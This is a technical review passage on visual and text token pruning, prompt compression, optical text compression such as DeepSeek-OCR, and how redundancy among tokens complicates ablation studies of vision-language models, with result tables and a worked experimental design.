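A common explanation for why pruning works on images is that a patch carries less information than a word. Tests on text only partly support this. Deleting a few words from a prompt can ruin an answer, but text encoders can drop about half their tokens and lose a point of accuracy or less, and a page of text rendered as an image can need far fewer tokens than the text itself.

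### Pruning the text around the image

Chen and colleagues also pruned the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B's prompt, one part at a time:

| Part pruned | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
| Half the visual tokens | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| User's instruction | 77.3 | 50.1 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| System prompt | 89.2 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 33.8 |
| First half of the system prompt | 17.5 | 27.8 | failed | failed |

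"Failed" means that the model no longer gave valid answers. Pruning the instruction did far more damage than deleting half the image. But half an instruction may be only five words, and nothing else in the prompt specifies the task. Half the image is 288 tokens, most of them next to a similar one. A fairer test would replace the image with a long passage of text, delete half of the passage after layer 2, and ask questions about it.

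The collapse in the last row has a different cause. The system prompt holds no information about the image or the question. The Nocaps score fell by 11 points when Chen and colleagues used FastV's ranking to select which system-prompt tokens to delete, but by 83 when they deleted the first half. FastV's ranking probably kept the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks. The model in the last row most likely failed because it lost these sinks, as Xiao and colleagues' text-only model did, so the result is poor evidence about how much meaning a word carries.

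Sinks alone are not enough, however. StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method, keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, and it scored 13.2 on Nocaps. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of a fundamental difference between image and text tokens. A simpler explanation is that StreamingLLM discards much of the image, which sits between the first tokens and the most recent ones.

### Text encoders that drop words

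Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, removed tokens from BERT layer by layer. Each layer sums the attention that a token receives from all the others and keeps the highest-scoring tokens, much as FastV does. Training determines how many tokens each layer keeps. For RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the input has 256 positions. The network kept 153 after the first layer, 80 after the sixth and 5 after the twelfth. Over all layers it processed 868 vectors instead of 3,072, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.4%.

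Some of the removed tokens were only padding, because BERT fills out shorter inputs with empty tokens. To test the removal of real words, Goyal and colleagues used film-review sentences of more than 16 tokens and kept only 16 positions in most layers. Accuracy was 87.4% with selection by attention and 83.4% when the network kept the same random positions in every sentence. On sentences of all lengths, selection by attention scored 88.3%, about four points below the full model. Deleting real words therefore lowers accuracy, but only modestly for such heavy pruning.

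Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that token vectors become more alike as tokens exchange information, so by the last layer almost any of them can be used for the prediction. BERT normally predicts from one special token, and using another position instead lowered accuracy on the film reviews by only 1.2% on average. The explanation would fit an image encoder equally well.

Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*, deleted every token whose average attention fell below a threshold, which the network learned separately for each layer. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT:

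| Test | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, pruned | Operations, all tokens (billions) | Operations, pruned (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5 | 86.5 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| QNLI | 92.9 | 92.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| RTE | 78.0 | 78.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 32.1 | 17.0 |

The unpruned model's compute varies from test to test, so these counts seem to reflect the actual length of the text, and padding cannot explain the reduction. SQuAD is the most demanding of the four tests because the model has to find an answer in a passage.

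EViT, the pruning method for image classifiers, also used training and lost 1.4 points of accuracy when it halved the computation of DeiT-S. The text encoders did no worse. The comparison is rough, because an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories and MNLI has only three possible answers. Still, text does not look much less redundant than photographs when attention runs in both directions and the network can adapt to pruning.

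### Compressing prompts

Prompt compression deletes words before the language model receives them, which corresponds to K=0. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model to measure how predictable each token is and deleted the predictable ones, so it relies directly on the kind of redundancy that masked training exploits.

LLMLingua treats the parts of a prompt differently. Many prompts contain an instruction, a series of worked examples and a question. By default the method keeps 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, and the examples have to fit into the rest. If τ is the share of tokens to keep overall and L the length of the prompt, the share of the examples that survives is

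$$\tau_{\text{ex}} = \frac{\tau L - (0.85\,L_{\text{ins}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{que}})}{L_{\text{ex}}}$$

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens of instruction, 50 of question and 1,900 of examples, and LLMLingua is set to compress it to a tenth of its length, or 200 tokens. The instruction and question keep about 88 tokens, which leaves about 112 for the examples. LLMLingua then deletes 94% of the examples but only a tenth of the question.

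The same distinction between a request and background material applies to the FastV experiment. A request can safely lose only a few words, while background material can lose much more, and for most questions an image is background material. Comparing pruned images with pruned instructions therefore doesn't separate the effect of the medium, image or text, from the effect of its role in the prompt.

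Jiang and colleagues report compression of up to 20 times with little loss in the best case. On a set of conversations, a score for word overlap between the model's replies and reference replies fell from 48.9 at 1.9 times compression to 40.8 at 3.3 times. A conversation presumably repeats itself less than a series of worked examples.

According to *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), a later version called LongLLMLingua adapts the method to long documents, and another, LLMLingua-2, replaces the predictability measure with a classifier trained on data from a stronger model. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) tested this family of methods with 30,000 queries. Where compression saved time, it left the quality of summaries, code and answers statistically unchanged. The saving was at most 18%, because deciding which words to delete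 also takes time.

Text vectors can be averaged as well as deleted. *No Mean Feat* (2025) proposes averaging neighbouring vectors as a simple baseline, the textual equivalent of pooling image patches. Another approach trains a model to condense a passage into a few "gist" tokens. Deng, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, found that these tokens caused only slight losses on questions about long documents but did worse on artificial recall tests. In one of the failure patterns they identify, surprising content gets lost, as small print does in a pruned image.

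### Text drawn as an image

Text can also enter a model as pixels. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, trained a model to transcribe pages from a small number of visual tokens. They tested it on 100 English pages, and the results for four groups of pages were:

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Text tokens per visual token (64 used) | Precision | Text tokens per visual token (100 used) | Precision |
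|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

One visual token can represent nearly ten text tokens with few errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if patches simply carried less information than words. The result for 20 text tokens per visual token is based on only four pages.

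A visual token has room for far more information than a text token. DeepSeek-OCR's vocabulary has about 129,000 word pieces, so choosing one takes at most log₂ 129,000, or about 17 bits. A visual token is a vector of 1,280 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it has room for 20,480 bits, while ten text tokens need at most 170. A model cannot use all of that room because it has to tell similar vectors apart, but a small fraction would be enough to hold the ten text tokens. Text tokens also become vectors when they enter the network. *Know Your Limits* (2025) notes that a token that fits in 16 bits then takes up thousands of bits.

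If the vectors account for the compression, an image of the text should be unnecessary. *Context Cascade Compression* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) tested this by having a small language model condense text directly into 64 vectors. At 19.7-fold compression, a larger model restored 98.4% of the text, compared with 59.1% for DeepSeek-OCR. The encoder in *Context Cascade Compression* has 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-OCR's has about 380 million, so size may explain some of the gap.

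Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, using the same decoder and training data for every method. Averaging neighbouring text vectors restored the text about as well as DeepSeek-OCR's encoder at moderate compression, and a small trained text encoder did better at every ratio. For continuing the text, the image worked about as well as keeping only the most recent words. It worked better than this shortened text for questions about specific facts. At about fourfold compression, the average log-likelihood of the correct answer was −1.75 with the image, −1.66 with the trained text encoder and −2.60 with the shortened text, compared with −1.07 for the full text.

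### Predictable and unpredictable pages

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, argue that DeepSeek-OCR guesses much of what it seems to read. They drew three kinds of text as images and measured the precision of the transcription:

| Text on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens | 256 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
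| English with absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random strings of letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

In one example, the model transcribed the invented name "Squeaker" as "Square". Absurd words hardly affected its transcription when it had 256 tokens, so it guesses mainly when it has too few tokens. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that separates recognising characters from modelling language, read 89.5% of the random text, so the letters were legible.

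The random strings are a harsher test than they appear because they contain much more information than English text of the same length. A letter drawn at random from 26 capitals and 26 small letters takes log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits. A letter in an English sentence takes far fewer, since its neighbours largely determine it. Any method that compresses English by exploiting its regularities has to do worse on text without them. The drop from 88.0% to 19.8% is good evidence that DeepSeek-OCR depends on those regularities, but text compressors like LLMLingua depend on them too. Because of this dependence, the ratio of ten text tokens per visual token holds for ordinary prose but would not hold for random strings.

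Transcribing a page is also easier than reasoning about it. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave several recent models articles of about 5,900 tokens, once as text and once as images, and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the text had 1.36 times as many tokens as the images, and by 11.8 points when it had 2.41 times as many. At the lower compression, the model could transcribe 98.7% of the words, so most of the content was available to it. With settings chosen to protect accuracy, the four general-purpose models reduced input by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.97, compared with tenfold compression for DeepSeek-OCR.

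Those four models also wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much output when they read from images, and most of the increase was reasoning. When Ge gave one of them, Kimi-K3, its own transcription as text, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning returned to normal. The images contained the words, but in a form harder for the model to use. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) cites other tests in which models have trouble with mathematics and with linking separate facts when text is drawn as images.

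### Models built to use few visual tokens

DeepSeek-OCR achieves its compression partly by merging patches inside the encoder. It divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches, which the first part of the encoder processes with attention limited to small windows. Two convolutional layers then each halve the height and width of the grid, leaving 256 tokens for the second part, where every token can attend to every other. Unlike ToMe, which merges similar tokens, this step always merges the same neighbouring patches, and the network learns during training what to keep from them.

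The number of image tokens such a model needs depends on what is on the page. Wei and colleagues trained DeepSeek-OCR at several image sizes at once, so one model can encode a page in 64, 100, 256 or 400 tokens. They measured its errors by edit distance, which is zero for a perfect transcription. With 64 image tokens, the distance was 0.12 for slides and 0.94 for newspapers, whose pages hold 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens. Cutting the newspaper pages into tiles and using several hundred image tokens lowered their distance to 0.12.

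Token counts are an even weaker guide to a page's content when they come from different models. On the English pages of the same test, DeepSeek-OCR had an edit distance of 0.127 with 795 tokens per page, and an older system, MinerU2.0, had 0.133 with 6,790. In principle, most of MinerU2.0's tokens could be deleted, because DeepSeek-OCR had a similar edit distance with about an eighth as many. That redundancy comes from the design of the model, since the pages are the same.

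Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VisCo*, trained a model to condense visual tokens into a few "memory" tokens. Using these together with the original tokens improved on the original model, so learned compression can apparently add something useful to the original tokens.

If a model has already removed most of the duplication, further pruning should hurt it more. Lv, Shi and Fu (2026), in *VPRune*, make this argument for FastVLM-1.5B, a compact model that represents an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 256 tokens. Each token covers 64 by 64 pixels, about 21 times the area of a LLaVA-1.5 token. Deleting 70% leaves 77 tokens, whereas the same pruning ratio leaves LLaVA-1.5 with 173. They compared several methods on five tests, one of which was ChartQA:

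| Method | Average, 20% removed | Average, 40% removed | Average, 70% removed | ChartQA, 20% removed | ChartQA, 40% removed | ChartQA, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 98.7% | 96.9% | 85.0% | 75.6 | 73.6 | 54.4 |
| VisionZip | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 35.1 | 35.3 | 29.1 |
| VPRune | 99.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 76.2 | 74.1 | 66.0 |
| No pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 |

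VisionZip kept 95.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance with 64 visual tokens, yet here it loses 18% with 205. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because removing twice as many tokens made almost no further difference. The loss must come mostly from something other than the number of tokens, possibly from the new position numbers that VisionZip assigns. VPRune keeps the original position numbers, chooses tokens for diversity and merges the deleted ones into similar tokens that it keeps.

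The difference between models is smaller with FastV. FastVLM kept 85.0% of its performance with 70% of its tokens removed, while LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 87.9% on a different set of tests with two-thirds removed. It is plausible that models that start with fewer visual tokens lose more when pruned, and the larger loss that FastV caused in InstructBLIP fits this, but these results do not measure the effect well. FastVLM still has some redundancy, since VPRune could remove 40% of its tokens with a performance loss of about 2%.

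### The medium and the tokeniser

Rendering text as an image allows a better comparison of text and image tokens than comparing photographs with sentences, because only the tokeniser changes. Ge rendered the same articles for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in different font sizes. At 28 pixels, the images used about as many tokens as the text. At 20 pixels, they used half as many, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.2%. At 16 pixels, they used a third as many, and accuracy on a subset of the questions was 6.5 points lower than with text. Half the visual tokens at 28 pixels could therefore appear redundant because of the font size.

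A camera or a program sets the number of pixels in a photograph, and beyond a certain resolution, more patches add little that helps answer a typical question. Text has no adjustable resolution, and its tokeniser has already compressed it. If the tokeniser split English into single letters, a sentence would have several times as many tokens, and a model could probably lose many of the vowels and still follow the meaning. Much of the contrast between visual and text tokens, including the idea that one patch carries less information than one word, therefore depends on how engineers divide the input.

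Some of the difference in redundancy between image and text tokens comes from the media themselves. A photograph usually contains large areas of sky, wall or grass, whatever the patch size, and most questions about it concern a small part of the scene. People who write instructions tend to leave out what the reader does not need. Long documents fall in between, because a question about a report may also depend on only a few of its sentences. Neither medium has much redundancy when the answer is an exact, unpredictable detail, such as a house number in a photograph or a password in a letter.

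## What redundancy does to ablation studies

If several visual tokens contain the same detail, a model can use all of them and still answer correctly when any one is missing. This is a problem for ablation studies, which remove or replace parts of a model's input to find out what the output depends on. If deleting a token has little effect, the model can do without it while the other tokens remain, but it may still have used the token's content when it was present.

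### An answer that ten tokens can supply

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a car that covers ten patches, and the model can get the colour from any one of the ten tokens. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers correctly from the set of tokens S, and 0 if it does not. With N for the full set, three common scores for a token i are

$$\text{delete one: } v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \qquad \text{keep one: } v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

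$$\text{Shapley value: } \phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the set of tokens that come before i in a random order, and the average is over all orders.

Deleting one of the ten tokens changes nothing, because nine others still show the colour, so each scores 0. Keeping only one gives the right answer, so each scores 1. For the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, the tokens join one at a time. Only the first of the ten to join changes the answer, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being first, so each scores 1/10. The table adds the opposite case, such as a long serial number that the model can read only from all ten of its patches:

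| Measure | Any one of ten is enough | All ten are needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one | 0 | 1 | Does the model need this token when it has all the others? |
| Keep one | 1 | 0 | Is this token enough by itself? |
| Shapley value | 1/10 | 1/10 | What is this token's fair share of the total effect? |
| Delete all ten | 1 | 1 | Does the answer depend on this group at all? |

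*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) works through the same problem for an investment strategy with two features, either of which alone produces the full return. Deleting one feature at a time gives them too little credit in total and adding one at a time gives them too much, whereas Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

Shapley values do not reveal redundancy. If ten tokens share the credit equally, each gets a tenth whether the ten are interchangeable or all indispensable. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value and still be redundant given the others. Comparing a token's delete-one score, measured with only that token removed, and its keep-one score, measured with only that token present, separates the two cases. The information measure that Wu, Wang and colleagues used to find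 the information horizon is a keep-one score. Computing exact Shapley values for 576 tokens would also require testing 2⁵⁷⁶ sets, so researchers estimate them from a sample.

Deleting the whole group shows whether the answer depends on it, but the researcher first has to guess which tokens belong to it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this difficulty for neurons and attention heads. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, taking away one rock makes no difference, so testing one cause at a time finds none. Mueller recommends testing combinations of components and activating a component where it is normally inactive.

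The ten-token example is extreme, though. Mueller notes that the effects of similar components in a neural network usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference. An experiment is more likely to detect these differences if it records the probability of the correct answer, not just whether the answer was correct.

A near-zero effect can also mean that the model does not use the token properly. In *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) represented aerial photographs by one token per object and asked the model whether a region contained a certain kind of object. Deleting the object's token lowered the probability of "yes" by only 0.002 more than deleting an irrelevant token. Yet swapping the tokens of different photographs lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16 points, so the model did depend on its visual tokens.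 After training that included edited examples, the effect of deletion rose to 0.049, so part of the original near-zero effect came from the earlier training.

The effect also shrank when the model received more input. In a test with the same images, questions and trained model, it halved from 0.204 to 0.102 as the number of tokens rose from 8 to 64. This could be because the other tokens duplicated information about the object, or because each token has less influence in a longer sequence. When the model also received the unedited image, the effect fell by 76–81%, as expected if the inputs are redundant.

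### What to put in the token's place

Researchers often remove part of an image by painting over it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared this with dropping tokens. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the tokens of the same patches from a small vision transformer. ResNet-50 classified a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. The transformer classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for changes in a prediction caused by how content was removed rather than by its absence.

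The bias can make an ablation study useless. LIME, a popular tool for explaining predictions, scores image regions by removing them in different combinations. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, the predictions changed about as quickly as when they blacked out random ones. When they dropped tokens from the transformer instead, LIME's ranking was clearly better than a random one.

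Vision transformers can also show missingness bias when researchers black out patches instead of dropping tokens. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan in which a vision transformer correctly found a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift between intact and ablated images. The bias varies with the share of the image removed, so it can distort a curve plotted over pruning ratios. A linear correction to the model's outputs reduced the bias.

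*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. That is probably too strong, since most of DeiT-S's accuracy loss under heavy pruning occurred because it had not been trained with missing tokens.

In a vision-language model, each way of removing a token has a side effect:

- Deleting it shortens the sequence. The remaining tokens should keep their original position numbers, since renumbering alone can ruin grounding.
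- Setting it to zero does not take it out of the attention calculation. In the first layer of a model like LLaVA-1.5, its key is zero, so its score before the softmax is also zero and its weight is proportional to e⁰ = 1. That can be more than many real tokens receive.
- Replacing it with an average token keeps the length and the positions, but the average may be a vector that never occurs in practice. Mueller cites a pair of neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so that their average is the empty centre.
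- Blurring the patch leaves its colour and rough shape, so it tests only whether the model needs the fine detail.

### Before the encoder, after it or inside the language model

The later a token disappears, the more places there are where its content may survive:

| When the token is removed | Where its content may survive |
|---|---|
| Before the image encoder | Similar patches elsewhere in the picture |
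| Between the encoder and the language model | Also in visual tokens that took in its content inside the encoder |
| After layer K of the language model | Also in visual and text tokens that attended to it in the first K layers |
| Only while the model writes its answer | Also in the question's tokens, at every layer |

How much information an ablation removes depends heavily on the encoder. In DINOv2, even an ordinary patch token often contains enough information to identify the main object in the photograph. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) found that an object's own tokens also contain information about other objects in the scene. Deleting a dog's tokens after the encoder may therefore leave evidence of the dog in the token for the grass beside it.

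Removing a patch completely requires stopping the encoder from using it. *Cloak* (2026), a method for hiding a robot's gripper from the model that controls the robot, does this without changing the sequence length. In every encoder layer, it adds minus infinity to the masked patches' attention scores before the softmax, so no other patch can attend to them.

Experiments on the language model often block only some of the paths from a visual token to the answer. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) stops text tokens from attending to certain visual tokens but lets the other visual tokens attend to the blocked ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) blocks attention to visual tokens only from the answer as the model generates it, after the question's tokens have attended to the image.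 A null result in either experiment would not rule out that the model used the blocked tokens through another path.

### Removing an object's tokens from LLaVA

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether information about an object is located in the tokens of its own patches. They used photographs in which the object covered about 2–4% of the image. To exclude objects the model could guess from the setting, they kept only photographs where it identified the object normally but failed once noise covered it. Between the encoder and the language model, they then replaced chosen tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images.

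The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong. The specific questions were ones like "What is on the bed?", and LLaVA-Phi is a related model with a different language model:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-1.5, describing the image | LLaVA-1.5, specific questions | LLaVA-Phi, "Is there a …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 13 | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| With adjacent tokens | 33 | 72% | 87% | 86% |
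| With tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 92% | 95% |
| High-norm tokens | 3 | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Highest-ranked by gradients | 40 | 49% | 50% | 27% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 17% | 2% |

Replacing only the object's own tokens left about two-thirds of the answers correct, but replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised the failure rate to between 72% and 87%. The neighbours evidently contained much of the same information, so the first test alone could understate how much the model relied on the object's tokens. Neo and colleagues conclude that object information is concentrated around the object's location, which fits with the finding that replacing 40 random tokens elsewhere did almost nothing.

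The random sets control for the number of tokens but not for their arrangement. Removing 33 adjacent tokens leaves a single gap in the image, whereas removing 40 random ones scatters the gaps across it. A connected block of the same size elsewhere in the image would be a better control. The filter also removes photographs in which the surroundings reveal the object, so the results probably overstate how much a model depends on an object's tokens in ordinary photographs. The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions are nearly all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from only about 40 photographs. The LLaVA-Phi results seem to come from 488 photographs and show the same pattern.

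Neo and colleagues also left the tokens in place and stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the object tokens and those adjacent to them in every layer. LLaVA-1.5 kept 67% of its performance on the specific questions, compared with 13% when they replaced the same tokens. The other text tokens presumably passed the information to the last token.

### Two copies of the same object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) applied this design to LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5, and also asked the models to locate the object. Their filter replaced the object with realistic background instead of noise. InternVL-3.5-8B named 83.3% of the objects with all its tokens, 33.2% without the object's tokens, and 81.7% with a random 48% of all tokens replaced. Its localization score fell from 72.6 to 11.3 without the object's tokens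 and to 59.0 with the random replacement. A researcher who measured only naming would conclude that almost half the tokens were unnecessary.

This model receives each image twice, as detailed tiles and as a small thumbnail, so it offers a real case of duplicated information. Removing the object from the thumbnail cost 9.5 points in naming, removing it from the tiles cost 6.6, and removing it from both cost 50.1. From these losses one can calculate all three scores for each view:

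| View | Delete one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | 9.5 | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| Tiles | 6.6 | 40.6 | 23.6 |

If the two views made separate contributions, removing both would have lowered the score by about 16 points. Schaumlöffel and colleagues interpret the much larger loss as synergy between the views. For naming, it looks more like redundancy, because either view is nearly enough on its own. For locating objects, removing both lowered the score by 61.4 points, while the separate losses of 36.4 and 9.7 add up to 46.1, so the views overlap less in that task.

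*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the tokens of the first object lowered the score for locating it from 84.5 to 19.6, but accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The paper concludes that the model does not need an object's exact location to judge the relation.

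That is plausible, but the model may also have inferred the object's rough position from other tokens. Also replacing the adjacent tokens reduced relation accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the same number of random tokens. The second object's position may also reveal the answer, since a plate on the right of the picture suggests that the cup is on the left. Replacing both objects at once would test this. LLaVA-1.5-7B's relation accuracy also barely changed, but it was only 24.8% before any tokens were replaced, which is about chance for this four-way choice, so it had little room to fall.

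### Deletion as a test of explanations

Researchers also use deletion to check attribution methods, which rank tokens by their influence on an answer. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked tokens first and record how quickly the original response becomes less likely. In an insertion test, they start without the tokens and restore the highest-ranked first. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests on Qwen3-VL-8B. On MMStar, the average likelihood during deletion was 0.352 with the paper's own ranking of visual tokens and 0.384 with the next best (lower is better). During insertion, it was 0.600 and 0.563 respectively (higher is better).

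Redundancy affects the two tests differently. In the car example, if a method ranks nine of the car's ten tokens first and the tenth last out of 576, the ranking looks perfect in the insertion test because adding the first token restores the answer. The same ranking looks useless in the deletion test, since the answer doesn't change until the last token is removed. Reporting both tests helps to show which mistake a method makes.

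Yuan and colleagues measure the likelihood of a whole response, including its written reasoning, with the model predicting each word from the original words before it. Once the response contains "the car is red", the model can predict a later "red" without the image. The test may therefore understate how much the model used the image to produce the response.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses small deletions, partly because heavily masked images are unlike anything in a model's training data. But small deletions are the most likely to leave a duplicate behind. Because both small and large deletions can mislead, it is better to measure a range of pruning ratios and compare each with random deletion at the same ratio.

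### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model uses the patches that show a house number. The researcher collects 1,000 photographs with a legible number and asks the model what each number is and whether the picture shows a door. The door question needs little detail and serves as a comparison. About half the photographs should show a door, so that always answering "yes" does not score well.

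1. Run the model with the full image and with no image. If the scores are $s_1$ and $s_0$, report any other score s as $(s - s_0)/(s_1 - s_0)$, the share of the image's contribution that remains.
2. Delete each of the number's tokens separately, then all of them together, then the group with its adjacent tokens. Also keep only the group and delete everything else.
3. For each group, delete equally many tokens elsewhere, both scattered at random and in a connected block of the same shape. Repeat this with several random choices.
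4. Delete random tokens from the whole image at ratios from 10% to 90% and plot both questions.
5. Repeat the group deletions before the encoder and after a middle layer of the language model. Keep the original position numbers throughout, and check the main results with average tokens in place of deletion.

Invented results for reading the number, with deletion between the encoder and the language model, might be:

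| Tokens deleted | Correct | Share of the image's contribution left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Any one of the number's 12 tokens | 78–80% | 97–100% |
| All 12 | 35% | 40% |
| All 12 and the adjacent tokens | 10% | 7% |
| 12 others, scattered | 79% | 99% |
| 12 others, in a block | 78% | 97% |
| The whole image | 5% | 0% |

Deleting the number's tokens as a group shows that they matter, although deleting them one at a time would suggest that they hardly do. The two controls show that neither how many tokens are missing nor the hole in the picture explains the effect. With the group gone, 40% of the image's contribution remains, mostly in the adjacent tokens.

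Deleting the same 12 patches before the encoder runs would help explain that 40%. If accuracy then fell to about 5%, the encoder must have copied the digits into neighbouring tokens. If it stayed near 35%, the pixels outside the 12 patches must still reveal the number, perhaps because the digits extend beyond them or also appear on a letterbox.

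## What pruning shows about where visual information is used

If a vision-language model answers as well as before when visual tokens disappear after layer K, it is tempting to conclude that the model has finished with the image by then. This assumes that the information in the deleted tokens has already moved into the text tokens. There are two other possibilities: the remaining visual tokens may carry the same information, or the question may never have needed it. A second run, in which the same tokens never enter the language model, can test the first explanation:

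| Why deletion after layer K does no harm | Expected result if the same tokens never enter the language model |
|---|---|
| The text tokens already hold the information | The score falls |
| The remaining visual tokens hold it too | No change |
| The question never needed it | No change |

### Running the model on the surviving tokens alone

Endo and colleagues ran this test by giving their Llama 2 model, from the start, only the tokens that FastV keeps after layer 3. The scores hardly changed, so transfer to the text tokens in the first three layers explains little or none of FastV's success. They favour the third explanation, that most of the questions need something from the image but not the details in the deleted tokens. The second also remains possible, because the image encoder may already have copied some of those details into the surviving tokens. Deleting the patches before they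 reach the encoder would help distinguish these two explanations.

Grounding does require detail, so early transfer should matter more there. Endo and colleagues selected a quarter of the tokens by attention without RoPE, at layer 3 or layer 8, and tested each selection in both ways:

| Grounding dataset | Layer 3 selection, others deleted after layer 3 | Layer 3 selection, others never entered | Layer 8 selection, others deleted after layer 8 | Layer 8 selection, others never entered |
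|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCID-Ref | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 15.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCO+ | 13.3 | 14.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| RefCOCO | 15.3 | 16.3 | 29.2 | 29.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model did slightly better when it never had access to the deleted tokens. Apparently, processing the whole image for eight layers added nothing to the text tokens that helped the model place a box. The full model averages 53.2 on these datasets, so the deletion clearly hurt performance, and early transfer did not reduce the loss. But the experiment covers only the first eight layers, and transfer could still explain why deletion at layer 16 does so little harm.

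### FastV before the first layer

Chen and colleagues also deleted tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B at K=0, before the language model. No text has attended to the image at that point, so they chose the tokens at random:

| Share deleted | Where and how | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50% | K=0, random | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 |
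| 50% | K=2, ranked | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 75% | K=0, random | 27.2 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 35.1 |
| 75% | K=2, ranked | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| 90% | K=0, random | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 34.7 |
| 90% | K=2, ranked | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |

At 75%, the Nocaps captioning score is 27.2 with deletion before the language model and 94.6 with deletion after layer 2, while A-OKVQA falls only from 75.5 to 72.8. These results could mean that the first two layers move most of what a caption needs into the text tokens, and that multiple-choice questions need much less. The gap could also come from the ranking, because the two settings select tokens differently.

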